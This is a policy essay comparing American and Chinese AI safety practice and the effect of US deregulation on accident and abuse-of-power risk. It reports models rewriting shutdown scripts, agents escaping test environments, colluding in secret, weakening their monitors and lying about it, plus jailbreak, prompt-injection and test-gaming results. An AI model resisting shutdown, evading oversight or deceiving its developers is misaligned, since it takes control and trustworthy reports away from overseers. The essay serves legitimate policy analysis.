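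The companies may have tested some of these models privately. The count also goes back to 2021 and gives small, harmless models the same weight as flagships, and the 3.6% would be easier to interpret alongside an American figure calculated the same way. Even so, nine results in time for release is very few. People deciding whether to use a new Chinese model have usually had no published safety test to consult.

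All five American companies in the index have published safety frameworks, and none of the Chinese ones has. A good framework commits a company in advance to precautions such as pausing work on a model that reaches a certain level of danger until it has better safeguards. But the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped their pledges to pause unilaterally. Sabina Nong, who led the collection of evidence, told Krishan that Anthropic used to promise to pause if its models crossed certain thresholds, whatever its rivals did, and now promises only to consider pausing if competitors pause too.

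This makes the frameworks least reliable when a race is close, which is when developers have the strongest reason to cut corners. They still have some value, because employees, journalists and regulators can compare a written plan with what the company does. They can't do this with DeepSeek, which never wrote a framework.

The countries are closer on outside evaluation than they were in the summer. In November 2026 Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, published a detailed test of a DeepSeek model, the *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment*. It covered cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, manipulation and loss of control. DeepSeek commissioned the work and paid a fee agreed in advance, but Concordia designed and ran the tests and interpreted the results. DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings.

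Outside testing in America has similar weaknesses. Google DeepMind and OpenAI also pay their testers, according to the Future of Life Institute, and almost no company gets a truly independent review of its own safety evaluations. OpenAI disclosed that outsiders finished testing its model only after it had been in wide use inside the company. Concordia's assessment seems to have come even later, about three months after release if the "0813" in the model's name is a date. Its testers could only send the model requests and read the answers. Still, the assessment makes one of Anthropic's criticisms partly out of date. Anthropic wrote in May that none of 13 top Chinese developers had disclosed tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks as of 2025.

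Chinese research on the safety of advanced AI is growing quickly. Concordia AI's monthly count of papers rose from nearly 15 in its May 2024 report to about 36 in June 2025 and 57 in April 2026, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). Most of the research groups are at universities, so the papers are better evidence of what Chinese scientists worry about than of what Chinese companies do. The companies show signs of change too. In the autumn, Concordia's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reported on a new safety department at ByteDance, DeepSeek's work to stop its agents from gaming their rewards, and Z.ai's decision to release its GLM-5.3 model in stages.

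The three leading American companies got a D or D+ for existential safety, the part of safety most relevant to losing control of a superintelligence. Every other company, including the Chinese ones, failed. The three American companies scored higher mainly because they publish more of their own alignment research and support more outside researchers. The graders still found no explicit safety strategy at any of the three, and called Anthropic's plan "sensible but entirely inadequate".

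### What the jailbreak results measure

The best-known evidence against Chinese developers comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. In its jailbreak tests, which Anthropic cites, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

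The evaluators also tested whether a stranger could hijack an agent by hiding malicious instructions in the material it was working on. According to BABL AI's *U.S. Evaluation Finds China’s DeepSeek AI Models Lagging, Risky*, agents running on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely as agents running on American models to follow such instructions, and in simulations they sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole data. DeepSeek's models also repeated CCP narratives four times as often as American models. The hijacking result, like the jailbreak result, concerns misuse by third parties. The result on narratives concerns abuse of power, since the Chinese state wants its companies' models to follow its line. None of these tests measured whether a model would resist correction by its own developers.

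Anthropic also cites an assessment of Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, that independent evaluators published in April 2026. According to Anthropic, Kimi failed to refuse CBRN-related requests far more often than the leading American models did. This matters a great deal if the worry is that terrorists will misuse AI. But how often a model refuses such requests doesn't establish whether it will deceive its developers about its own work or shut down at once when told to.

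Many safety comparisons depend on refusals, perhaps because refusals are easy to count. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a "safety index" on 1 December by citing recent incidents in which models caused harmful side effects while pursuing their goals. Those incidents were accidents, but the index measures how reliably models refuse harmful requests while answering harmless ones. Artificial Analysis, which tests and ranks AI models, calls the index a first step.

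Refusals may still be a rough guide to how careful a company is overall. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind scored highest in the Future of Life Institute's index on both current harms and risk assessment. But Z.ai and Alibaba scored higher than Meta on current harms and lower on risk assessment. Protection against misuse and protection against accidents can also change at different speeds. In May 2026 Concordia AI reported in the title of its quarterly monitoring report that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated.

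Much of the public case against Chinese safety practice comes from Anthropic, which competes with DeepSeek and Moonshot and recommends chip controls that would hold both companies back. CAISI is part of the US government, which is competing with China over AI. These interests are a reason to check what each test measured before accepting Anthropic's conclusion that Chinese developers are less safe in general, but they don't make the results wrong. The Future of Life Institute, which sharply criticises Anthropic, also ranks Chinese companies well below it.

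### Tests closer to loss of control

Concordia AI tested for loss of control, with mixed results. DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 showed limited ability to copy itself, improve itself or act covertly over long periods. But when Concordia ran it without extra guardrails, it rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being switched off in 40% of relevant cases, compared with 12% with guardrails. The 40% figure is the relevant one for anyone who downloads the model and runs it without guardrails.

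American models have this problem too. Palisade Research, an American nonprofit, reported in 2025 that OpenAI's o3 model sometimes sabotaged a script meant to shut it down. To compare the countries properly, someone would have to run the same tests on current models from both, and the models would have to behave during them as they do in ordinary use.

The second condition is becoming difficult to meet. Concordia found that DeepSeek's model often recognised the shutdown test as a test, and advises caution in interpreting the results. A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual or treat the scenario as a game. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reports that within a few months Chinese models went from almost never noticing tests to noticing them nearly as often as American ones. If noticing a test makes a model behave better, earlier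 comparisons may have favoured American models. Later comparisons are fairer in that respect but less informative about either country.

### What China's rules require

Chinese developers work under binding national rules that have no American federal equivalent. The main ones are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023. To offer the public a service that could influence opinion, a company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. Its model must uphold "core socialist values" and must not produce anything that incites people to subvert the state or damages the country's image. The rules also prohibit discrimination, obscenity and incitement to violence.

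Much of this protects the state from criticism. The technical standards that companies use to test their models include political requirements, according to a July 2026 study cited by the campaign group Human Rights in China (HRIC, 2026). The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and officials use it for both the security of the Party's rule and the reliability of a machine. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warns people looking for common ground with China that parts of what the state means by AI safety are unsafe by the standards of freer societies. For example, a chatbot meets an *anquan* requirement by refusing to discuss the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square, but the refusal does nothing to prevent an accident.

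Since September 2025, China has required companies to label AI-generated text, images, sound and video, both visibly and in the file's metadata. This mainly helps against fraud and other misuse, though it could also help censors trace a satirical video. The clearest example of a binding Chinese rule about accidents is the one on AI companions, in force since 15 July 2026. It prohibits virtual partners for children, as AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* explains. Companies don't intend these products to harm their users, so the harm counts as an accident, though a much smaller one than losing control of a powerful system.

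China has so far relied on guidance to address frontier risks. A revision of the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 mentions AI but adds no binding duties for developers, according to AI Safety in China. After issuing rules on generative AI, the Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator, did not hurry to issue more binding rules. Instead, it works through TC260, a committee that writes technical standards and updates a national safety framework every year, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*.

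The newest version, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), came out in September. In the preface, the committee observes that AI is beginning to improve itself, and calls for watching whether its speed and direction will exceed what people can predict and control. Preventing loss of control is one of the framework's five principles, and a long appendix covers managing the risks of agents. The committee also makes promoting innovation the "first priority", and companies are not legally required to follow the framework.

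Chinese officials take loss of control of AI more seriously than Jackson Wagner assumed on LessWrong in 2025, when he thought that China often seemed not to be considering the problem. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that policymakers there have been preparing for some of the same dangers that Anthropic's researchers warn about. It is less clear how urgent they consider these dangers. According to AI Safety in China, a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control of AGI in late 2025 but made it a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term. AI Safety in China also reports that a think tank under the industry ministry added frontier risks to its safety benchmark in February 2026. Companies register for its assessments by invitation, so a developer that expects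 a bad result can presumably decline.

The strongest point in favour of the Chinese system is that regulators already have a procedure for keeping a chatbot off the market for its politics, and they could add a shutdown test to it. But the 2023 rules apply only to services that companies offer to the public in mainland China, and they exempt research and development inside a company. A developer could train a dangerous model and use it internally for months without the rules ever applying. The most alarming American accidents of 2026 happened this way, before the developers had released anything.

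### The American incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of an internal testing environment that the company had thought secure and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. These agents were probably the swarm that alarmed Amodei. OpenAI had not told them to attack anyone. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) describes later revelations that the agents had been secretly communicating and working together before the attack. Anthropic's agents had also reached the internet from a supposedly secure environment and hacked into companies. Members of Congress demanded urgent action to find out what had happened and prevent it from happening again.

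By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Later that month it described two cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the systems that monitored them. One of the agents then falsely denied it, ABC News reported. OpenAI was slower to disclose at least one other incident. An agent breached a Medicare data portal in June, but the Australian government learned of it only in September.

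No Chinese company has published anything like this list. The Future of Life Institute's graders did note one incident at Alibaba in which an agent acted without permission, and some thought the company had handled it properly. If we only counted disclosures, American developers would look much more dangerous than Chinese ones.

The number of published incidents depends on how many tasks a company's agents carry out, how often they go seriously wrong, how often anyone notices and how often the company publishes what it finds. For example, an American company's agents might carry out a million tasks, with one in 50,000 going seriously wrong, and the company might publish 18 of the 20 incidents. A Chinese company's agents might carry out 100,000 tasks, with one in 5,000 going seriously wrong, and the company might publish 2 of its 20 incidents. The American company would appear nine times as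 dangerous, although both had 20 incidents and the American agents were a tenth as likely to go seriously wrong on any given task.

The numbers are invented, but there is evidence that capability and openness both affect the real count. Concordia AI concluded that DeepSeek's model could help people find and exploit weaknesses in software but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. If that is right, the model could not have done what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face, however careless DeepSeek had been. Companies that publish safety results for 3.6% of their models also probably don't publish most of their accidents. An attack on another company is harder to hide because the victim may notice it, but the victim could easily mistake a runaway agent for an ordinary criminal.

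The American disclosures are evidence of containment failures as well as honesty. OpenAI and Anthropic built agents that could break into other companies' systems and put them in environments that failed to contain them. They probably take more precautions than DeepSeek does, but their systems need more. For now, a fairly careful developer at the frontier may cause more harm than a fairly careless one with a weaker model.

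That advantage will not last if Chinese models continue to follow American ones by six to nine months. Chinese developers would soon have agents capable of similar attacks, and current evidence suggests they would test them less and release some as open-weight models, which nobody can recall. This is the best argument that American leadership reduces accident risk, but it depends on American developers using their lead to learn how to contain such agents and then sharing what they learn with everyone else, including their Chinese competitors. OpenAI's disclosures are useful for this reason.

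### Differences among American models

Gray Swan, an American security startup, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 with results on how often agents cheat at tasks across 25 scenarios. Cheating is closer to misalignment than failing to refuse a harmful request is, because the agent is pursuing a good result by means its developers did not want, but it is still far from loss of control.

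| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

All five models are American, and the worst cheated almost 80 times as often as the best. OpenAI has the best result despite its long list of incidents, most of which involved earlier models. xAI does badly, as it did in the Future of Life Institute's index. Google made both the third-best model in the table and the worst, so even the company is a poor guide to how a particular model will behave. A customer or regulator who knows only that a model is American knows very little about whether it cheats.

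## How does federal deregulation affect accident risk?

When some American developers are much less careful than others, the government can make all of them meet a minimum standard. No president has yet done this for frontier developers. Joe Biden came closest in October 2023, when he ordered them to report what they were training and what their safety tests had found. Donald Trump revoked that order on the day he returned to office, and his administration then tried to stop the states from regulating AI. In 2026 it began asking companies for safety measures but was unwilling to require them.

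The table lists the main federal measures, with Biden's order first for comparison.

| Measure | Effect on safeguards against accidents | Does it bind developers? | What happens to a company that ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's order 14110 (October 2023) | Added reports on large training runs, security and test results | Yes | Possible prosecution |
| Order 14148 (20 January 2025) | Removed those reports | No | Nothing |
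| Order 14179 (23 January 2025) | Told agencies to remove other measures that came from Biden's order | No, only agencies | Nothing |
| AI Action Plan (July 2025) | Told agencies to cut rules and review past enforcement, but kept government research and testing | No | Nothing |
| Order 14365 (December 2025) | Tries to block state AI laws | No, it is aimed at states | Nothing, though state laws still apply |
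| Order 14409 (June 2026) | Added government access to some models before release | No | No legal penalty |
| White House Accord (September 2026) | Added promises of monitoring, controls, audits and board reviews | No | No legal penalty |
| Deadlines for the Accord (3 December 2026) | Added dates for those promises | No | No legal penalty |

### The reports Biden required

Biden's order applied to companies developing "dual-use foundation models", which are roughly general-purpose models powerful enough to threaten national security. The order required the Commerce Department to make these companies report any training they were doing or planning, how they protected their models from theft, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to get a model to do something harmful (Federal Register, 2023). Until the government had written guidance for such tests, the reports had to include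 anything the company had found out about biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence events, and "the possibility for self-replication or propagation", which is the item most clearly about loss of control.

The reporting duty covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations in total, or more than 10^23 if they were trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report those too. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the government demand information from industry and makes wilful refusal a crime.

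Companies had to file reports, but the reporting rules didn't require them to run a particular test, pass one, or tell anyone about an accident. A company that discovered its model could copy itself had to inform the Commerce Department but could still release the model.

The reports might still have helped, because they covered what companies did before release, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 from an internal testing environment. Officials who knew that OpenAI was training models with strong hacking skills could have asked how it planned to contain them. But the order did not let them demand better containment, so keeping it probably would not have prevented the attack.

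Biden also told agencies to write guidelines for red-teaming and auditing AI, and to work towards making parts of the government's safety guidance mandatory for critical infrastructure. The Trump administration later complained that his order "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". The order probably was leading to regulation, whether or not it would have been onerous, and losing the rules that might have followed may have mattered more than losing the reports.

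### What the administration removed in 2025

Trump revoked Biden's order 14110 together with 77 other orders and memoranda. The reasons he gave in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) concern diversity programmes, the border and climate policy, not AI. Three days later, in order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), published in the Federal Register, he described AI policies such as Biden's as barriers to American innovation. He told officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of America's "global AI dominance". Agencies that could not do so at once had to grant every exemption the law allowed in the meantime.

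In July, the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) turned to enforcement. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies for unfair or deceptive conduct, even if no law mentions AI. The plan directed a review of all FTC investigations begun under Biden to make sure they did not "advance theories of liability that unduly burden AI innovation". It also directed officials to review the commission's existing orders and settlements and seek to change any that were too burdensome. These reviews matter for accident risk because opponents of safety rules often say that fear of legal consequences will make companies careful anyway.

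Other parts of the plan have little to do with accidents, such as the proposal to delete references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the government's AI risk framework. Some parts could make accidents less likely, including the sections on evaluating AI systems, responding to AI incidents, and research into control and interpretability (working out what happens inside a model). CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI*, a summary from a research centre at Georgetown University, connects this research to the difficulty of using unpredictable systems for national security. LawAI, which studies AI law, expected each of the plan's three interpretability proposals to be useful for the security of frontier models. However, the government and the researchers it funds would do all of this work, and developers can ignore it.

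In December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register). It creates a group of Justice Department lawyers whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. It also directs the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws and withhold some broadband money from the states that passed them. The president can't repeal a state law by order, so developers still have to obey these laws unless a court or Congress blocks them.

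Trump's main example was a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, and the law firm Pillsbury reports that the Justice Department joined a lawsuit by xAI against it. But the order also directs officials to look for laws that might unconstitutionally force developers to disclose or report information. Disclosure and reporting requirements are central to the frontier-safety laws in California and New York, which partly make up for the lack of federal rules.

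Trump does want a "minimally burdensome" national standard, and the order tells the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal disclosure standard that would override conflicting state ones. His administration has since proposed a framework for Congress to pass. According to the summary in *White House National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policies, the framework would override state AI laws without creating a new regulator. It had not become law when AGORA collected the text in July 2026. If Congress replaced the state laws with only a weak standard, developers would have even fewer duties than they do now.

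### Promises in place of rules in 2026

By the spring of 2026 the administration was taking more interest in upcoming AI models. In May, GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House* reported that the three companies had agreed to let CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, evaluate early versions of their models. On 2 June Trump signed order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It has the National Security Agency decide, using classified tests, which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers of those models can then give the government access for up to 30 days before they share them with other trusted partners.

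A May draft of the order allowed a review period of up to 90 days, while some people in the industry had wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The final order shortened the period, but the law firm Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) still calls the order the administration's "most significant step toward federal oversight" of AI. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), from the law firm Ropes & Gray, describes it as voluntary in form but emphasises how many procedures it creates, including the classified tests and the review period.

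As a safeguard against accidents, the order has some large gaps. The NSA tests how well a model can hack, which is sensible after a year in which agents broke into other organisations' computers, but a model's skill at hacking does not show whether it will hack without being told to. The 30 days also come shortly before a model leaves the company, whereas Biden's reports began with training. An agent that escapes during internal testing may do its damage before the government has seen it. (China's 2023 rules have a similar gap.)

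Outsiders also can't tell how the review works. In September, more than three months after Trump signed the order, a group of organisations asked him to publish the framework (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

The order explicitly does not authorise compulsory licences or approval before release. It directs the Attorney General to prioritise cases against people who use AI, including agents, to break into computers, which addresses third-party misuse. The main computer-crime law it cites requires intent, so it probably would not apply to a company whose agent broke into another company's systems without being told to.

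The White House Accord on Super Intelligence deals with accidents more directly. Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed it on 29 September. The companies promised internal controls, teams to monitor them, outside audits and oversight by their boards. Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

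The Accord initially had no target dates. On 3 December the administration's AI task force, chaired by the director of national intelligence, agreed on some with the companies. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026 each company should have a team to monitor the safety of its models, an external auditor, and a public timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to have held a meeting of independent board members to review its compliance.

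The controls are meant to monitor the alignment of models and ensure that they "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Unexpected access of this kind is a fair description of what went wrong at OpenAI and Anthropic in the summer. Biden's reporting rules, at least, never required anything so specific about loss of control. But the companies choose and presumably pay their own auditors, an arrangement Karpf compared to Enron's, and Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could meet the hiring deadline on December 31 and then receive no report for a year.

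### From missing rules to accidents

The argument that weak rules cause accidents has several steps, and the evidence for some is much better than for others.

The first risk is that companies will use or release models they haven't properly tested. OpenAI, for example, used a model widely inside the company before outsiders had finished testing it. But it is hard to blame the revocation of Biden's order for this, because the order never required such a test. A stricter law might have followed the order and made OpenAI wait, but that is only an inference.

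Companies may also keep quiet about accidents, which prevents other developers from fixing the same weakness before it causes something worse. The Australian government learned of the Medicare breach months late, which is direct evidence of slow reporting. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the administration's task force told companies in October to report such incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", so the administration evidently saw a problem too. But it has not set out in law what a company must report or how soon, and Biden's reporting rules didn't either.

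Companies face no federal penalty for cutting corners on safety, and none of the federal measures since January 2025 includes one. It is uncertain how much difference a penalty would make. A fine of a few million dollars would have little effect on a company that spends billions on training, but the power to keep a model off the market would have a large effect, because a delay of even a few weeks could put a company behind its competitors.

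The last step is that careless companies push careful ones to test less. A company that tests for an extra month may lose customers to one that doesn't, so it tests less the next time. Models of AI races predict much the same. The nearest thing to direct evidence is Anthropic's retreat from its promise to pause regardless of what its rivals did, which we would expect from a company afraid of losing customers to them. A federal rule could remove this fear because it would apply to competitors too.

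However, Anthropic had the highest safety score in the Future of Life Institute's index and was also ahead of its competitors when Karpf wrote about it, so being more careful than they were has not obviously made it uncompetitive. It might have been even more careful if every company had faced the same rule, but nobody has measured that.

Strong federal rules would probably make accidents rarer. There is much less reason to think that accidents became more common because Trump revoked the weak existing rules. American companies have weakened some of their promises since January 2025, but competition increased and models became more capable over the same period, and either could explain the change.

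### Would early rules have tested the right things?

One objection to safety rules is that governments write them before anyone knows what to test. Biden's order gives this objection some support. Its threshold was based on the amount of computation used in training, and as developers learn to build better models with the same amount, a fixed threshold exempts increasingly dangerous models. The order named only a few hazards, which seemed worrying in 2023. If Congress had required tests for those hazards, companies might have spent 2026 preparing their models to pass them while their agents learned to work together in secret.

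If a law makes a model's release depend on one test, the developer has a strong reason to train the model to pass that test, which may not make the model safer.

The difficulty of predicting what will go wrong is a good argument against fixing tests in law, but a much weaker one against making companies report what they find, because officials can require companies to report problems that nobody predicted. Biden's order also told the Commerce Department to update its thresholds regularly. The Trump administration has had the same difficulty with voluntary measures. The NSA will test for hacking because that was the obvious danger in June 2026, but it may not be in 2028.

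### Do lawsuits, reputation and good intentions do the job already?

Even without AI-specific laws, a company that causes harm can be sued and may lose customers. This gives companies good reason to guard against accidents of moderate size. If a hospital loses its records to a runaway AI agent, it can sue the company responsible, and other hospitals will hear about the loss and may stop using the company's products.

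Lawsuits are a weaker deterrent against the largest accidents. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion has a model with a small chance of doing $20 trillion of damage. The company can lose at most $1 trillion, so it has a financial reason to care about only a twentieth of the possible damage. If people lose control of AI completely, there may be no courts left to sue in. Victims also can't sue the company unless they know that an escaped agent harmed them rather than an ordinary hacker. Reputation has the same weakness, because customers can't punish a company for an accident they never hear about. Compulsory reporting would therefore make lawsuits and reputation more effective.

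A stronger reply is that American developers adopted most of their safety practices without a federal mandate, including the safety frameworks that Chinese companies lack despite China's binding rules. Federal law wasn't what made the leading American companies more careful, so removing federal rules was unlikely to end that care.

Voluntary precautions vary between companies and are easy to withdraw. xAI published a framework too, and still did badly in the Future of Life Institute's index. A rule would improve the least careful company much more than the most careful one, which matters because one careless company is enough to cause a catastrophe. The Accord at least includes SpaceX, so the least careful of the large American developers has made the same promises as the others.

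### What would safety rules cost the lead?

The administration objects that rules would slow American companies down and let China win. Trump wrote in the December order, "To win, United States AI companies must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation." This could be true of some rules and not others, so it helps to estimate how much a given rule would slow companies down.

In 2025, Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, estimated the cost of safety laws like those California and New York were then debating or passing. These laws require the biggest companies to publish a safety policy, test whether their models could help cause mass casualties, and tell the government if they could. He put the annual budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that already ran similar tests, at about $5 million and $15 million. He rounded the total up to $25 million for a large company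 and compared it with the $25 billion to $75 billion he expected OpenAI to spend on training GPT-6. Testing would add 0.1% to the lower figure. People who had worked at AI companies told him that staff time, complexity and delay would cost more than the tests themselves, and suggested a total of about 1%.

Alexander allowed another 1% for the rules that safety advocates were likely to ask for next, such as outside audits and a way to verify where chips are. If America has ten times as much computing power as China, a 2% cost reduces its effective advantage to about 9.8 times. He estimates that a tenfold advantage is worth one to two years. If equal multiplications of computing power are worth equal amounts of time, a 2% cost shortens that lead by about 0.9%, or three to six days. Even a 10% cost would shorten it by only about two to four weeks.

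The estimate could be too low. Alexander was guessing at the cost of training GPT-6, and if a frontier model costs $2.5 billion instead of $25 billion, the same $25 million of testing is 1% of the cost and the total might be closer to 10%. He also mostly counted money, but companies fear losing time more. A company two months ahead of its nearest American competitor would lose half its lead if it alone waited for the June order's 30-day review, so no company would want to be the only one waiting. If Congress made the review compulsory and they all waited, their ranking would stay the same.

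The American lead over China in released models would shrink from, say, nine months to eight. It would then stay at eight, because companies could keep working on their next models while the government examined the current ones. The 90 days in the May draft would have reduced it to six. These losses are real but modest, and they bring no benefit unless the government uses the time to find and fix problems. A rule that stopped companies from training new models, as Amodei's proposed law could, would shrink the lead much more, because each pause would add to the last.

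Alexander's 1% estimate is a convincing answer to people who say that reporting, testing and audits are too great a burden for America. These measures mostly give the government information about what is happening. The estimate doesn't show that every useful safety rule would be such a small burden, and Alexander accepts that future rules might slow American AI substantially. If the danger turns out to be as serious as Lifland thinks, preventing a catastrophe will take years of delay, a burden far greater than 1%.

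Alexander also argues that people who worry about the lead should worry much more about chips. He cites a projection that selling advanced chips to China would cut America's advantage in newly added computing power from 10–30 times to about twice. He criticises David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, for opposing safety rules while trying to loosen chip controls.

Some safety rules may help America to stay ahead. Security strong enough to stop a hostile AI from escaping also makes it harder for a Chinese spy to break in. Biden's order required developers to report how they protected their models. Trump revoked the order in the name of American leadership, but this requirement might have helped to preserve that leadership.

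Finally, Alexander argues that small rules now could prevent harsher ones later, because governments tend to overreact after a disaster, as they did with aviation after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The federal government has not overreacted to the incidents of 2026; its response so far has been an accord without legal force. But nobody died in those incidents, so they are only a limited test of the argument.

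### Is "deregulation" still the right word?

"Deregulation" still describes the law. At the end of 2026, no binding federal duty has replaced the reports that Trump abolished, and his administration continues to oppose state laws. But the word is misleading if it suggests that the government has lost interest. The government now tests some models before release, tells companies to report accidents and sets dates for them to hire auditors. The White House was also considering making the Accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. If it did, "deregulation" would no longer be accurate.

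"Voluntary" measures can also be more coercive than they sound. Ten days after Trump signed the June order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. A company that ignores the Accord may reasonably fear something similar. But that fear is a poor substitute for a rule, because companies don't know which kinds of carelessness officials will punish, and officials can overlook a dangerous model from a company they like.

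Federal deregulation weakens the claim that American leadership makes accidents less likely, but how much depends on what the claim means. If it means only that the leading American developers take more precautions than Chinese ones, deregulation makes little difference, because those precautions did not come from federal rules. However, a company under pressure can drop them more easily than it could if they were required by law.

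Deregulation does more damage to the claim that a lead gives America time to be careful, because that depends on American companies waiting together. The government could make them all wait, but it has chosen not to claim that power. The Accord sets deadlines for hiring an auditor but doesn't require companies to hold back a model until the auditor has finished.

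## How does federal deregulation affect the risk of abuse of power?

Rules on what companies may build are separate from rules on what the government may do with AI. A law that makes developers test new models doesn't stop the police from using those models to track protesters, and a president could abolish every duty on developers without giving the police any new powers. The orders that removed Biden's reporting duties for developers are therefore weak evidence, by themselves, that abuse of power has become more likely. Changes to the limits on the government's own use of AI matter more, as does the power officials have over the companies that supply it.

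### Limits on the government's own use

In March 2024 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which supervises federal agencies for the president, told agencies how to handle AI that affects people's rights or safety. In January 2025 Trump ordered OMB to revise these instructions, and in April OMB replaced them with memorandum M-25-21. The new memorandum covers "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a main basis for decisions that significantly affect someone's rights or safety. It presumes that some uses are high-impact, such as identifying people by their faces in public places.

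Agencies had a year to start testing these systems before use, assessing their impact, monitoring them and offering people a way to appeal. An agency that can't comply has to stop using the system unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver. OMB kept much of Biden's structure, but it dropped the duties to check for discrimination and to tell people when AI had contributed to a decision against them. No longer telling people makes abuse easier to miss, because those who don't know that AI played a part are unlikely to challenge its use.

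Neither memorandum applies to national security systems, a legal category that includes systems for intelligence work, military command and weapons. Biden covered those in an October 2024 national security memorandum, with a framework that barred agencies from using AI to track people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights, unlawfully suppress free speech, infer someone's religion or sexual orientation from biometric data, or remove humans from decisions about using nuclear weapons.

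Trump did not revoke this memorandum in January 2025, but he ordered a review of all Biden's national security memoranda to decide which to rescind. Presidents can change such documents in secret, so outsiders can't be sure that agencies still follow the list. The list was never a strong protection, because a president can withdraw it at any time and victims of a violation cannot sue under it.

### Two arguments about deregulation

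One argument for deregulation is that rules for developers give officials power they can abuse. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, argues that a government that vets models before release can demand concessions, because it can block a company's revenue. Those concessions might serve the public at first but later restrict speech. The institute warns that the US government could come to resemble China's, which decides what AI products people can use and what those products may output. The comparison has some merit, since China's security assessments cover politics as well as ordinary harms.

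The opposite argument is that abuse goes unseen when nobody is required to disclose anything. People often notice an accident because something breaks, but officials or executives who abuse AI will try to hide what they are doing, and someone under secret surveillance may never find out.

How well disclosure guards against abuse depends on who receives the information. Biden's order sent developers' reports to the Commerce Department, which answers to the president. Those reports might have helped officials catch a company abusing its models, but they would not have helped the public detect abuse by officials. That would require agencies to tell Congress, the courts or the public how they use AI.

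### What the Pentagon and Anthropic wanted

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin, describes how the relationship broke down. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users were looser than its commercial terms. They allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these prohibitions and could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do.

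In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered similar wording in all the department's AI contracts. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

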